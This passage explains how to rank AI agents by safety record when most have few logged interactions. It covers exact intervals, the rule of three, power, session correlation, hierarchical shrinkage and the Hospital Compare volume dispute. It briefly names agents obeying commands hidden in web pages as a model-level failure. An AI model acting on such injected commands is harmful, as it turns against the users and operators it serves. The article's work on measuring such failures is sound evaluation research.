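# Ranking AI Agents by Safety Record When Most Have Few Observed Interactions

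## Safety records, failure rates and how little a short record shows

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machinery, such as software that issues refunds at a help desk, a coding assistant that edits files, or a car that drives itself. Ranking agents by safety record means ordering them by how often they have failed at such work. Companies that buy agents could use such a ranking, as could regulators and agents that deal with other agents on their owners' behalf. But most agents have hardly any record. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an average of two to seven ratings per rated agent on three public blockchain registries where clients leave feedback. The same problem arose earlier with surgeons, whose caseloads for any one operation can be small, and much of the relevant statistics was developed in medicine.

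### What a record has to state

Identifying an agent takes more than the name of its model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and manages its memory. The study tested 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks, varying how much the agent knew in advance, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, how long it had, and which of three sizes of model it ran on. What the agent knew in advance affected task scores more than the size of the model did. These scores do not measure safety failures, but there is no obvious reason why failures should be less sensitive to the set-up. Because the operator chooses much of the set-up, an agent should be identified by its operator as well as its model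 and harness. A deployment is one agent in use in one setting, such as one company's help desk or one city's roads.

If an agent's identity is defined strictly, every update to the model or the harness creates a new agent with an empty record, which is one reason records stay short.

A failure is an event that meets a stated definition of unsafe behaviour or harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a study of tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, points out that the scoring rule determines which events count. A stricter judge who flags borderline outputs will report a higher failure rate for the same model, so the failure rates of two agents scored by different judges cannot yet be compared.

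Failure counts also need a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, counted in interactions, tasks, hours or miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that an agent with more users can have more failures without being less reliable, and it treats exposure as part of the question rather than as a correction to apply afterwards. Bare incident counts are worse still, because according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) they mix the frequency of harm per use with the amount of use and people's willingness to report. Percentages can also mislead. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer's "0%" with no denominator and no rounding rule does not identify a count of exactly zero. For example,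 four failures in 1,000 also round to 0% to the nearest whole percent.

Finally, the numerator and denominator must count the same unit. Kaur takes an example from the model card (the published technical summary) of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that on four of 328 test prompts (1.2%), the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so a buyer would care about the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the card.

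The raw failure rate is observed failures divided by exposure. The underlying failure rate is the rate the agent would show over unlimited exposure to the same kind of work. A buyer wants to know the underlying rate but can see only the raw one.

### Five agents and their intervals

In this example, five agents come from a large group whose average failure rate is 2%. All five do the same kind of work under the same definition of failure.

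| Agent | Failures | Interactions | Raw failure rate | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% to 45% |
| B | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| C | 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| D | 6 | 300 | 2% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| E | 60 | 2,000 | 3% | 2.3% to 3.8% |

The intervals in the last column come from the binomial model, which treats each interaction as a toss of the same biased coin. The agent fails every time with the same probability p, its underlying failure rate, and no interaction affects any other. The chance of exactly k failures in n interactions is then

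(n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to place k failures among n interactions.

A 95% interval runs this calculation backwards. It collects the underlying rates under which the observed record would not have been much of a surprise. For C, the lower limit is the rate at which an agent would have one or more failures in ten only 2.5% of the time, and solving 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives about 0.3%. The upper limit is the rate at which an agent would have one failure or none only 2.5% of the time, which comes to about 45%. For A and B there is no lower limit to find, so the full 5% goes to the upper end. (Splitting it as for C would push A's upper limit to 52%.)

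This is the exact method of Clopper and Pearson. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes its guarantee that, whatever the underlying rate, the interval will contain it in at least 95% of repeated records. The guarantee describes how the method performs over many records, not the probability that C's rate lies between those two limits. Calculating that probability would require a prior view of what rates agents tend to have.

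The guarantee makes the intervals rather wide, but changing the formula doesn't make up for a short record. The textbook alternative, the raw rate plus or minus about two standard errors, gives C an interval from −9% to 29%. It gives A an interval of zero width, as if five clean interactions had proved that A never fails. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that this formula is inadequate for small samples and for rare events, and cites recommendations for Wilson's interval, a compromise that is less cautious than Clopper and Pearson's. Wilson's formula gives C about 2% to 40%. Those ends are only a few points from Clopper and Pearson's, and the interval is still wide because C has only ten interactions.

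When the agents are sorted by raw rate, A and B tie for first, followed by D, E and C. E ranks above C even though E is the only agent whose interval excludes the 2% average, and so the only one whose record shows it to be worse than average. A and C have nearly the same interval, although they are at opposite ends of the ranking.

### Clean records and the rule of three

The most common short record is one with zero failures, and it is also the most tempting to over-read. An agent with an underlying failure rate of p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of completing n interactions without a failure. An average agent, with a 2% rate, would match A's five failure-free interactions 90% of the time, and an agent with a 10% rate would still do so 59% of the time.

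The upper limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This gives the 45% for A and the 7% for B. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so a shortcut is to estimate p as 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) later presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications, on the condition that n should exceed 30.

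The rule gives B a limit of 7.5%, close to the exact 7.2%. It gives A a limit of 60%, well above the exact 45%, because ln(1 − p) is not close to −p at rates that high. In a letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne calculated that the rule overstates the limit by 20% or more when n is below nine, and proposed using 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 44.8% for A. The statisticians he was writing to replied that spreadsheets had made such shortcuts unnecessary, and that with very few observations it was more important to consider what one knew beforehand.

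The rule is very accurate for long records, and it shows how many interactions a strong safety claim requires. Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 1,000 means setting 3/n = 0.001, which gives n = 3,000. Kaur calculates the exact figure as 2,995 clean interactions. A bound ten times lower requires about ten times as many, so 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. B has 40 clean interactions and would need almost 3,000 more without a failure to reach the 1 in 1,000 bound. A single failure along the way would raise the total to about 4,700.

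Weaker claims need fewer observations. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a check of 20 components that produced no false alarms. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, and the check passed because the protocol had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. A small sample with no failures can be enough if the acceptable failure rate is set beforehand and is high.

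Treating an upper limit as an estimate can be misleading, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's case of a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. A new dye had caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's upper limit is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, while its raw rate is zero. Neither number is a sensible basis for choosing between the dyes. Winkler and colleagues' second example shows that the pessimistic number can also err in the dangerous direction, by making a real illness look less likely. A newborn tested positive in a screening programme that had produced roughly 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive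 rate gave a 1.8% chance that the child had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the false-positive rate gave 5.3%.

The same thing would happen if a buyer ranked the five agents by upper limit. D and E would come out best and A and C worst, largely because D and E have long records and A and C have short ones, and new agents would always go to the bottom.

### How chance fills both ends of a table

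Suppose that 1,000 agents are identical. Each has an underlying failure rate of exactly 2%, and each has ten recorded interactions. The binomial formula gives the table that someone would publish:

| Failures in 10 | Raw failure rate | Agents out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 817 |
| 1 | 10% | 167 |
| 2 or more | 20% or more | 16 |

None of these agents has a raw failure rate of 2%, because a rate measured over ten interactions must be a multiple of 10%. A reader would see 817 agents with perfect records and 16 that appear to fail at least ten times as often as the average. These differences are entirely due to luck. If the 16 each handled another ten interactions, about 13 of them would have no failures, and anyone who had retrained or warned them in the meantime would probably think that was the reason.

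Longer records narrow the spread of raw failure rates. If each of the 1,000 identical agents had 300 interactions, as D has, about 964 of them would have between 2 and 11 failures, or a raw rate between 0.7% and 3.7%. The top of that range is still about five times the bottom, even though the agents are identical, but no agent would have a rate of 20%.

Real tables mix short and long records, and the short ones collect at the top and bottom. With ten interactions, the observed failure rate can only be 0%, 10% or higher, so it can hardly land near the average. Among the five agents, the three with the fewest interactions rank first, second and last. Such a ranking is therefore a poor way to find the safest or most dangerous agents unless all of them have many interactions and a similar number of them.

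### The chance of catching a bad agent

Some agents are less safe than others, and a safety record should show which ones. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size when that difference exists. It depends on how much the agents have been observed, the size of the difference, and how often the tester is willing to flag an agent that is no worse than the others.

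Take an agent that is three times worse than average, with an underlying rate of 6% against the group's 2%, and ten interactions. The tester wants to flag no more than 5% of average agents by mistake. One failure in ten cannot be the trigger, since 18% of average agents have at least one. Two or more failures can, since only 1.6% of average agents have that many. The chance that the bad agent reaches two failures is

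1 − 0.94^10 − 10 × 0.06 × 0.94^9 = 1 − 0.539 − 0.344 = 0.12.

So with ten interactions, the test misses the bad agent 88% of the time. With 40 interactions, the trigger becomes three failures and the power rises to 43%. Reaching 80%, a common target when researchers plan a study, takes around 150 interactions and a trigger of seven failures. A finding of "no significant difference from average" is therefore almost uninformative for an agent with ten interactions, because that result is expected whether the agent is good or bad.

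Comparing two agents is harder than comparing one with a known average, because both records are uncertain. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 test prompts per model to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% one with 80% power. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the power for that comparison is 23%. A single model needs only 299 prompts without a harmful response to bound its rate at 1%. A test can therefore show that two agents are both acceptable and still be much too short to show which is safer.

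Whether a failure or a clean record is stronger evidence depends on the length of the record. Kaur measures the weight of a result by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for a bad agent divided by its probability for an acceptable one. If an agent's failure rate is either 6% or 2%, A's five clean interactions favour the 2% rate by only 1.2 to 1, whereas one failure in those five would have favoured the 6% rate by 2.5 to 1. A clean record over B's 40 interactions favours the 2% rate by more than 5 to 1. Even one failure in 40 would favour the 2% rate slightly, because an agent with a 6% rate would be expected to fail two or three times. In a very short record, a single failure is therefore more informative than a clean result, but a ratio of 2.5 to 1 is a reason to keep watching the agent rather than to reach a verdict.

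### Repeated interactions count for less than they seem to

These figures all assume that interactions are independent, but in practice they come in related groups. A help-desk agent that misunderstands a customer's first message is likely to get the next few wrong too. A coding agent that uses the same faulty tool ten times may fail all ten times for the same reason.

Statisticians usually measure how alike interactions within a session are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between sessions rather than within them. It is 0 when two interactions from the same session are no more alike than two from different sessions, and 1 when each session goes entirely well or entirely badly. In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how this correlation affects the variance of the raw rate, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance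 with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies his result to language models. If every session has B interactions, the variance is 1 + ρ(B − 1) times what it would be if all the interactions were independent. This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of interactions by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent interactions that would carry the same information.

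If an agent has 100 interactions in ten sessions of ten, and the correlation within a session is ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The record is then equivalent to 100/5.5, or about 18, independent interactions. Longer sessions would barely help, because a session's effective size approaches a limit of 1/ρ as it grows. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives this limit for repeated judgments by a model. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is two, so ten sessions can never be equivalent to more than 20 independent interactions.

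A correlation of 0.5 is in line with measured values. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents on the same questions, mostly 64 times each, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that when models judged the same item ten times, the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Both sets of figures concern correct answers on repeated test items. They can't be applied directly to safety failures in a customer's session, where the correlation could be lower, but they make it hard to assume that it is zero. Even when correlation is high, one run does not settle the matter. Wiedmann and colleagues found that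 rerunning an identical configuration changed whether the agent finished its task in 42% of configurations.

The effective sample size is an approximation, and Kaur warns against using it in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. The recommended practice is to report the exact interval for the actual count alongside an interval from a model that allows for the correlation. A rougher check is to calculate the upper limit at the two extremes. If the agent with 100 interactions had no failures, and all 100 were independent, its upper limit would be 3%. If all the interactions in a session always had the same outcome, it would in effect have ten trials without a failure and an upper limit of 26%. Without some estimate of ρ, a reader cannot tell where between those two figures the limit should lie.

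Deliberate probing is the extreme case. If an expert sends an agent a hundred attacks, each shaped by the response to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. An independent repetition has to start again with a different operator or random seed, and carry nothing over.

When tasks differ much more from one another than repeated runs of one task do, a fixed number of runs is better spread across many tasks than concentrated on a few. In Mustahsan and colleagues' comparison of two ways to divide 400 runs, a hundred tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with forty runs each. By the same reasoning, a buyer learns more about an agent from a hundred customers who each dealt with it once than from ten customers who each dealt with it ten times.

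## Estimating many agents together with hierarchical models

The records of similar agents are also evidence about an agent's failure rate. If agents of its kind fail about 2% of the time, one with no failures in five interactions probably fails at close to that rate, and one with a single failure in ten probably fails less than 10% of the time. A hierarchical model applies this reasoning by estimating all the agents' rates together, treating them as draws from a common distribution. It moves each agent's estimate from its raw rate towards the group average. This movement, called shrinkage, is larger for agents with shorter records.

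### From a group of agents to an estimate for one

The simplest hierarchical model for failures per interaction is the beta-binomial, which has two layers. In the lower layer, an agent with underlying failure rate p has y failures in n interactions with the binomial probability used for the intervals above. In the upper layer, p itself varies from agent to agent and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The density at p is proportional to

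p^(mM − 1) × (1 − p)^((1 − m)M − 1).

Here m is the group's mean failure rate, and M is the strength of the distribution. The variance of the agents' underlying failure rates is m(1 − m)/(M + 1), so a large M means that the rates cluster tightly around m.

To estimate one agent's rate, the analyst multiplies this density by the probability of the agent's record, which is proportional to p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y). The exponents add, and the product is another beta distribution, whose mean is (mM + y)/(M + n). The same number can be written as

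w × (y/n) + (1 − w) × m, where w = n/(n + M).

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the agent's raw rate and the group mean. M can also be read as the number of imaginary interactions added to every agent's record. With m = 2% and M = 50, the model in effect adds one failure and 49 successes, then calculates the rate as usual.

Those two values describe a group in which the median agent fails 1.4% of the time and one agent in twenty fails more than 5.9% of the time. For the five agents, they give these estimates:

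| Agent | Record | Raw failure rate | Weight on own record (w) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 5 | 0% | 0.09 | 1.8% | 0.05% to 6.6% |
| B | 0 in 40 | 0% | 0.44 | 1.1% | 0.03% to 4.1% |
| C | 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.17 | 3.3% | 0.4% to 9.1% |
| D | 6 in 300 | 2% | 0.86 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 3.7% |
| E | 60 in 2,000 | 3% | 0.98 | 3.0% | 2.3% to 3.8% |

A and B no longer tie, because 40 clean interactions are better evidence than five. C's one failure puts its estimate only 1.3 percentage points above the group mean, and E's estimate hardly changes.

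These intervals answer the question that the Clopper-Pearson intervals could not. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that C's underlying rate lies between 0.4% and 9.1%. But A's upper limit is now 6.6%, where Clopper and Pearson's method with 2.5% at each end gave 52%, and A's five interactions have very little to do with the drop. An agent with no interactions at all would get an estimate of 2% and an upper limit of 7.3%. Nearly everything the model gives for A is information about the group, and a buyer who takes it for a finding about A will be misled. (An agent that re-registers to shed a bad record gets the group average back as well.)

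### Estimating the mean and the strength

The analyst has to estimate m and M from the agents' records, all of them at once. The mean is the easier of the two, since it is roughly the total number of failures divided by the total number of interactions. M comes from how widely the raw rates are spread. If every agent has n interactions, the variance of the raw rates is

m(1 − m)/n × (1 + (n − 1)/(M + 1)).

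The first part is what chance alone would produce. The second part is the design effect again, with agents in place of sessions and an intraclass correlation of 1/(M + 1). With m = 2% and 100 interactions per agent, chance alone gives the raw rates a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 2.4 points, the variance is about 2.9 times what chance would produce. Setting the design effect to 2.9 and solving for M gives about 50.

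Real records differ in length, so software usually searches for the m and M that make the whole collection of records most probable. For a single record, that probability is the binomial probability averaged over all the values p might take:

(n choose y) × B(mM + y, (1 − m)M + n − y) / B(mM, (1 − m)M),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. Multiplying these probabilities across agents gives the quantity to maximise.

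Empirical Bayes uses the best-fitting m and M as if they were known. A fully Bayesian analysis gives m and M prior distributions and carries the uncertainty about them through to each agent's interval. When the group is very large, the choice barely affects the estimates. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) fitted a fully Bayesian version of the US Medicare agency's model of heart-attack deaths to 4,289 hospitals, and their hospital effects correlated 0.9994 with those from the agency's own software. With a few dozen agents, m and M are much less certain, and intervals that ignore this uncertainty are too narrow.

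M is especially hard to estimate when nearly all the records are clean. With only one interaction per agent, the records contain no information about M. A group in which every agent fails 2% of the time would produce the same records as a group in which 2% of agents always fail. The two groups differ in how often the same agent fails more than once, and short records rarely contain repeat failures. The following table shows the expected results for 1,000 agents with five interactions each, when m is 2% and M takes three different values.

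| | M = 10 | M = 50 | M = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with no failures | 918 | 907 | 904 |
| Agents with one failure | 67 | 86 | 92 |
| Agents with two or more failures | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Resulting estimate for C (1 failure in 10) | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The clearest difference between M = 50 and M = 500 is in the number of agents with repeated failures, which differs by about three in a thousand, and chance alone could easily change that number by two or three. Five interactions is a realistic record length, within the range of averages on the blockchain registries. With 100 agents, the expected number with two or more failures is below one for either value of M, so the data can hardly distinguish them. The analyst's prior assumption about M then largely determines C's estimate. A careful analyst would report the estimates under several values of M, or take M from a similar group with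 longer records and say so.

### Reliability

The same variances show how much of a table is real. Reliability is the share of the observed variation between agents that reflects real differences. The real differences have variance m(1 − m)/(M + 1). Chance adds, on average across the agents, m(1 − m)M/((M + 1)n). Dividing the first by the sum of the two, nearly everything cancels, leaving

reliability = n/(n + M).

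This reliability equals the weight w, so the model weights an agent's raw rate by how reliable it is. M is also the number of interactions at which half of the observed variation is real. If M is 50, then 50 interactions give a reliability of 0.5, 200 give 0.8, and 450 give 0.9. C's ten interactions give 0.17.

If the agents were more alike, with M = 500, it would take 2,000 interactions to reach 0.8. A record long enough to separate agents in a mixed group can be far too short when all the agents are about equally safe, so no fixed minimum number of interactions will suit every table.

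The n in this formula should be the effective sample size. The earlier agent's 100 interactions were worth about 18 independent ones, so its reliability is roughly 0.26, rather than the 0.67 obtained from the full count.

### What shrinkage improves, and for whom

Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate as a whole. The statistician Charles Stein proved in 1956 that, when three or more averages are estimated at once, the raw averages are not the best estimates for minimizing total squared error. He and Willard James later published a formula that shrinks the averages and has a lower expected total error than the raw averages do, whatever the true values are.

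Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the result famous with a baseball example in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). They used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The early averages had a mean of .265, and the James-Stein formula moved each one about four fifths of the way towards that mean. This reduced the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022, and the shrunken estimate was closer than the raw average for 16 of the 18 players.

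Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the sample, started at .400. The formula predicted .294, and he hit .346. The raw average was too high by .054 and the shrunken one too low by .052, so shrinkage gained almost nothing. It did worse with Ellie Rodriguez, who started at .222 and went on to hit .226, because the formula replaced his nearly accurate early average with .256. Similarly, an unusually dangerous agent may have an accurate early record but a published estimate that makes it look safer than it is.

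The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but the error for any one player or agent can still be higher. It also assumes normally distributed averages with known variance. George and colleagues warn that this is a very special situation, so the theorem doesn't prove that shrinkage can do no harm. Unusual cases are also a problem when assessing hospitals and clinics. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) describes unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch that compared shrunken estimates with separate estimates for each centre. The shrunken estimates had a lower average error, but they had a higher error for centres with exceptional performance and less power to detect them. Shrunken estimates are therefore a sensible choice for a buyer who wants good estimates across many agents, though a regulator looking for the few worst agents would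 have reason to examine the unshrunken records too.

### Failures per mile or per hour

Some exposure does not come in separate interactions. A car that drives itself accumulates miles, and a monitoring agent accumulates hours. The usual model for such records is the gamma-Poisson. The number of failures y over an exposure t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, where λ is the agent's underlying rate per mile or per hour. The rates vary between agents according to a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values, with mean m and a strength b measured in the same units as the exposure. The estimate is

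(mb + y)/(b + t) = w × (y/t) + (1 − w) × m, where w = t/(t + b).

The formula has the same form as before, with b miles in place of M interactions, and reliability is again equal to w.

Suppose that the deployments in a group average two crashes per million miles and that b is one million miles. A deployment with no crashes in 250,000 miles gets an estimate of (2 + 0)/1.25, or 1.6 per million. One with three crashes in 500,000 miles has a raw rate of six per million and an estimate of 3.3. One with 30 crashes in 20 million miles has a raw rate of 1.5 and an estimate of 1.52.

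The exposure can also be the number of failures expected from an average agent doing the same work. The raw rate then becomes an observed-to-expected ratio, the group mean becomes 1, and agents with little work get estimated ratios close to 1.

### Deployments that share a model or an operator

Many deployments share an AI model or an operator, so a hierarchical model can add levels for both. Hierarchical models usually work with the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), because effects can be added on that scale without producing a rate below 0 or above 1. A deployment's log-odds is the overall average plus effects for its AI model, its operator and the deployment itself. The analysis estimates how much each kind of effect varies.

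*League tables and their limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter), an analysis of published comparisons between schools and between hospitals, describes extending a hierarchical model to three or more levels, or to overlapping groups, as straightforward. Deployments would need overlapping groups because one operator may use several models and one model may serve many operators. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2013) describes a version for pupils who change schools, which weights each school's effect by the time the pupil spent there. The same approach would suit a deployment whose operator replaced the model halfway through the record. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing tests of AI systems, fits models with nested levels.

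The extra levels can change an estimate considerably. For a new deployment with ten clean interactions, shrinking towards an overall mean of 2% with M = 50 gives an estimate of 1.7%. If other deployments of the same model have long records and average 4%, shrinking towards that figure with the same strength gives 3.3%.

Sharing a model justifies this kind of borrowing for failures that originate in the model, such as misreading an instruction or obeying a command hidden in a web page, but not for failures that depend on the deployment's tools and permissions. A help-desk agent that can only draft refunds for a person to approve cannot send money to the wrong customer, however often its drafts are wrong, so its clean record is poor evidence about a deployment that uses the same model and pays refunds directly. Wiedmann and colleagues found that an agent's prior information affected its scores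 more than the size of its model, which is another reason not to borrow too freely. Deployments that share an operator may also have the same permissions and human checks, in which case they could be a better guide.

The data can partly determine how much to borrow. If deployments of the same model differ from one another as much as they differ from deployments of other models, the estimated variation between models will be close to zero, and sharing a model will barely affect the estimates. But estimating that variation requires a fair number of models with several deployments each. With only three models, the estimate would mostly reflect the analyst's prior assumptions.

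### Exchangeability and the choice of group

Every model in this section assumes that the agents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change what the analyst expects of them before seeing any failures. Their failure rates can still differ. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter assume exchangeability by default because institutions should be broadly similar after suitable adjustments.

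Exchangeability fails when the analyst already knows of differences between agents that bear on safety. If half the agents can make payments and the other half can only answer questions, a single group mean will be too low for one half and too high for the other, and this error will mostly affect the estimates for agents with the shortest records. The usual solution is to let the mean depend on the known characteristics. Each agent's estimate then shrinks towards the average for similar agents, and exchangeability has to hold only among agents that share those characteristics.

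The length of the record may itself be relevant knowledge. Whether to use it was the subject of a long dispute about American hospitals.

### The dispute over Hospital Compare

Hospital Compare was a website where Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, published hospital results, including 30-day death rates for heart-attack patients. Medicare's statistical model added a hospital effect to the log-odds of death implied by each patient's risk factors. It treated the hospital effects as draws from a normal distribution with a single mean. The site then reported each hospital's ratio of predicted to expected deaths, multiplied by the national death rate. Expected deaths were the number that would have occurred if an average hospital had treated the same patients. Predicted deaths used the hospital's shrunken effect instead of its raw death count.

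There were good reasons to shrink the estimates. Ash and colleagues give the example of a hospital that admitted two heart-attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, while the national rate was about 16% and almost all hospitals' true rates would lie between 5% and 25%. In 2006 the median hospital had only 15 Medicare heart-attack patients, and a quarter had fewer than five.

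Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare mortality model and the volume-outcome relationship*, objected to the average towards which Medicare's model shrank small hospitals' death rates. Using claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals, they found that the model gave small hospitals death rates well below those observed, and that adding volume, the number of patients treated, improved its predictions. Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions*, also linked higher volume to lower mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. For heart attacks, the association disappeared above about 610 patients a year.

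Data from single hospitals could not settle the disagreement, because three patients are too few to show whether a prediction for their hospital was right. George and colleagues, who include Silber and Rosenbaum, instead tested the predictions for small hospitals as a group. They fitted several models to two years of Medicare data and checked them on the next six months. In those six months, 1,302 patients went to hospitals in the lowest fifth by volume, each of which had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. The researchers matched each of these 1,302 patients with five patients of similar age and health at hospitals in the highest fifth.

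| | Low-volume hospitals | Matched patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one mean for all hospitals | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a mean that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The type of model Medicare uses predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap was 8.5. The model treated patient volume as irrelevant, and its predictions for hospitals with so few patients mostly reflected that assumption.

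The proposed remedy kept shrinkage but changed its target. In the simplest version, the mean hospital effect becomes γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volume + 1), so a small hospital's estimate shrinks towards the average for hospitals of its size. Medicare's model is the special case in which γ₁ is zero, so an estimate near zero would have supported it. George and colleagues estimated γ₁ at −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096, so the hospital effect on mortality falls as volume rises.

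The Medicare agency had meanwhile funded a committee of six statisticians, appointed by the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies, to consider the criticisms of its model. The committee, Ash and colleagues, defended hierarchical models and the strong shrinkage of small hospitals. They also made evaluating shrinkage targets that depend on hospital characteristics a top priority. They declined to take a side on volume itself but raised three objections to it.

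The simplest objection was that a target based on volume would be unfair to small hospitals that perform well, because it would pull their estimates towards the poor results of other small hospitals. The committee suggested adding characteristics that might identify the good ones, but noted that in Silber and colleagues' analysis these barely changed the target once volume was included. Another objection was that a hospital may have few patients because its earlier care was poor. The committee thought that using volume from earlier years would probably avoid this problem, and saw a strong case for using the number of beds, which does not respond to recent results in the same way. Finally, mortality at small hospitals might be high because their patients are sicker in ways that the data don't record and the adjustment for patients' health therefore misses. A target based on volume would then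 count the patients' condition against the hospital.

George and colleagues later answered part of this. Mortality was strongly associated with the number of beds a hospital had in 2008, before any of the deaths in their data, so recent poor results reducing volume cannot fully explain the pattern. The objection about unrecorded illness is harder to dismiss. Before matching, patients at the low-volume hospitals were on average 84 years old, compared with 78 at the high-volume ones, and matching can only balance recorded characteristics. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that Medicare's predictions were still too low for the deaths that actually occurred.

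Part of the disagreement was about purpose. Ash and colleagues distinguish between judging a hospital against a national standard, which was Medicare's task, and helping a patient decide where to go. For the patient, they recommend a rich model with all the relevant hospital characteristics. Someone having a heart attack should want the best available prediction, even if it is partly based on the results of other small hospitals, but a hospital facing a public judgement has a better claim to be assessed on its own record. Even for that judgement, the committee was willing to consider using volume to set the shrinkage target, but insisted on keeping it out of the expected number of deaths, because otherwise a ratio of 1 would mean only that a small hospital was typical of small hospitals.

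*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) tested the committee's suggestion on a different treatment, heart-valve replacement, with 115,084 patients at 1,166 hospitals. In the quarter of hospitals with the lowest volume, those with fewer than 25 cases, patients as a group died at 1.90 times the expected rate. Standard shrinkage gave the median hospital in that quarter a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.02. With a target based on volume, the hospitals' ratios were consistent with the group's actual result. The paper also converted both sets of estimates into ratings of one to five stars, which disagreed for 29.1% of hospitals in the lowest-volume quarter. Of the 93 hospitals in that quarter with three stars under standard shrinkage, 56 dropped to one or two under the volume-based target.

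Medicare did not publish results for hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, and among the rest, the two methods gave different star ratings to only about one in ten. Glance and colleagues conclude that standard shrinkage does not distort the published star ratings, but their figures suggest that it distorts the estimates behind them. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had a combined ratio of 1.37, while standard shrinkage gave the median hospital in this group a ratio of 0.98. As of 2020, the researchers knew of no one who had submitted a hospital measure with volume-based targets to the National Quality Forum, which endorses hospital measures. They thought Medicare should publish results for very small hospitals where the risks are high, while accepting that this would label some good hospitals as poor.

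The group check that exposed the problem at small hospitals would also work for AI agents. Suppose that 1,000 agents have five interactions each and the model shrinks all their estimated failure rates towards 2%. Together they should have about 100 failures in 5,000 interactions. If they had 200, the target would be too low for agents with short records, even though this couldn't be detected from any single record. With a target of 4% and M still at 50, A's estimate would rise from 1.8% to 3.6%.

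The direction of the error could be different for agents than for hospitals. Little-used agents may have higher failure rates than average if they are unfinished products or if users abandoned them after failures. They may have lower rates if they are specialised agents that their operators supervise closely. The hospital results are still a reason to check whether record length predicts failure.

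## From estimated rates to ranks

C ranks last of the five agents by shrunken estimate, with an estimated failure rate of 3.3% against 3.0% for E. But under the same model, the probability that an agent's underlying rate is above the group's 2% average is 99.8% for E and only 67% for C, so ranking by that probability puts E last.

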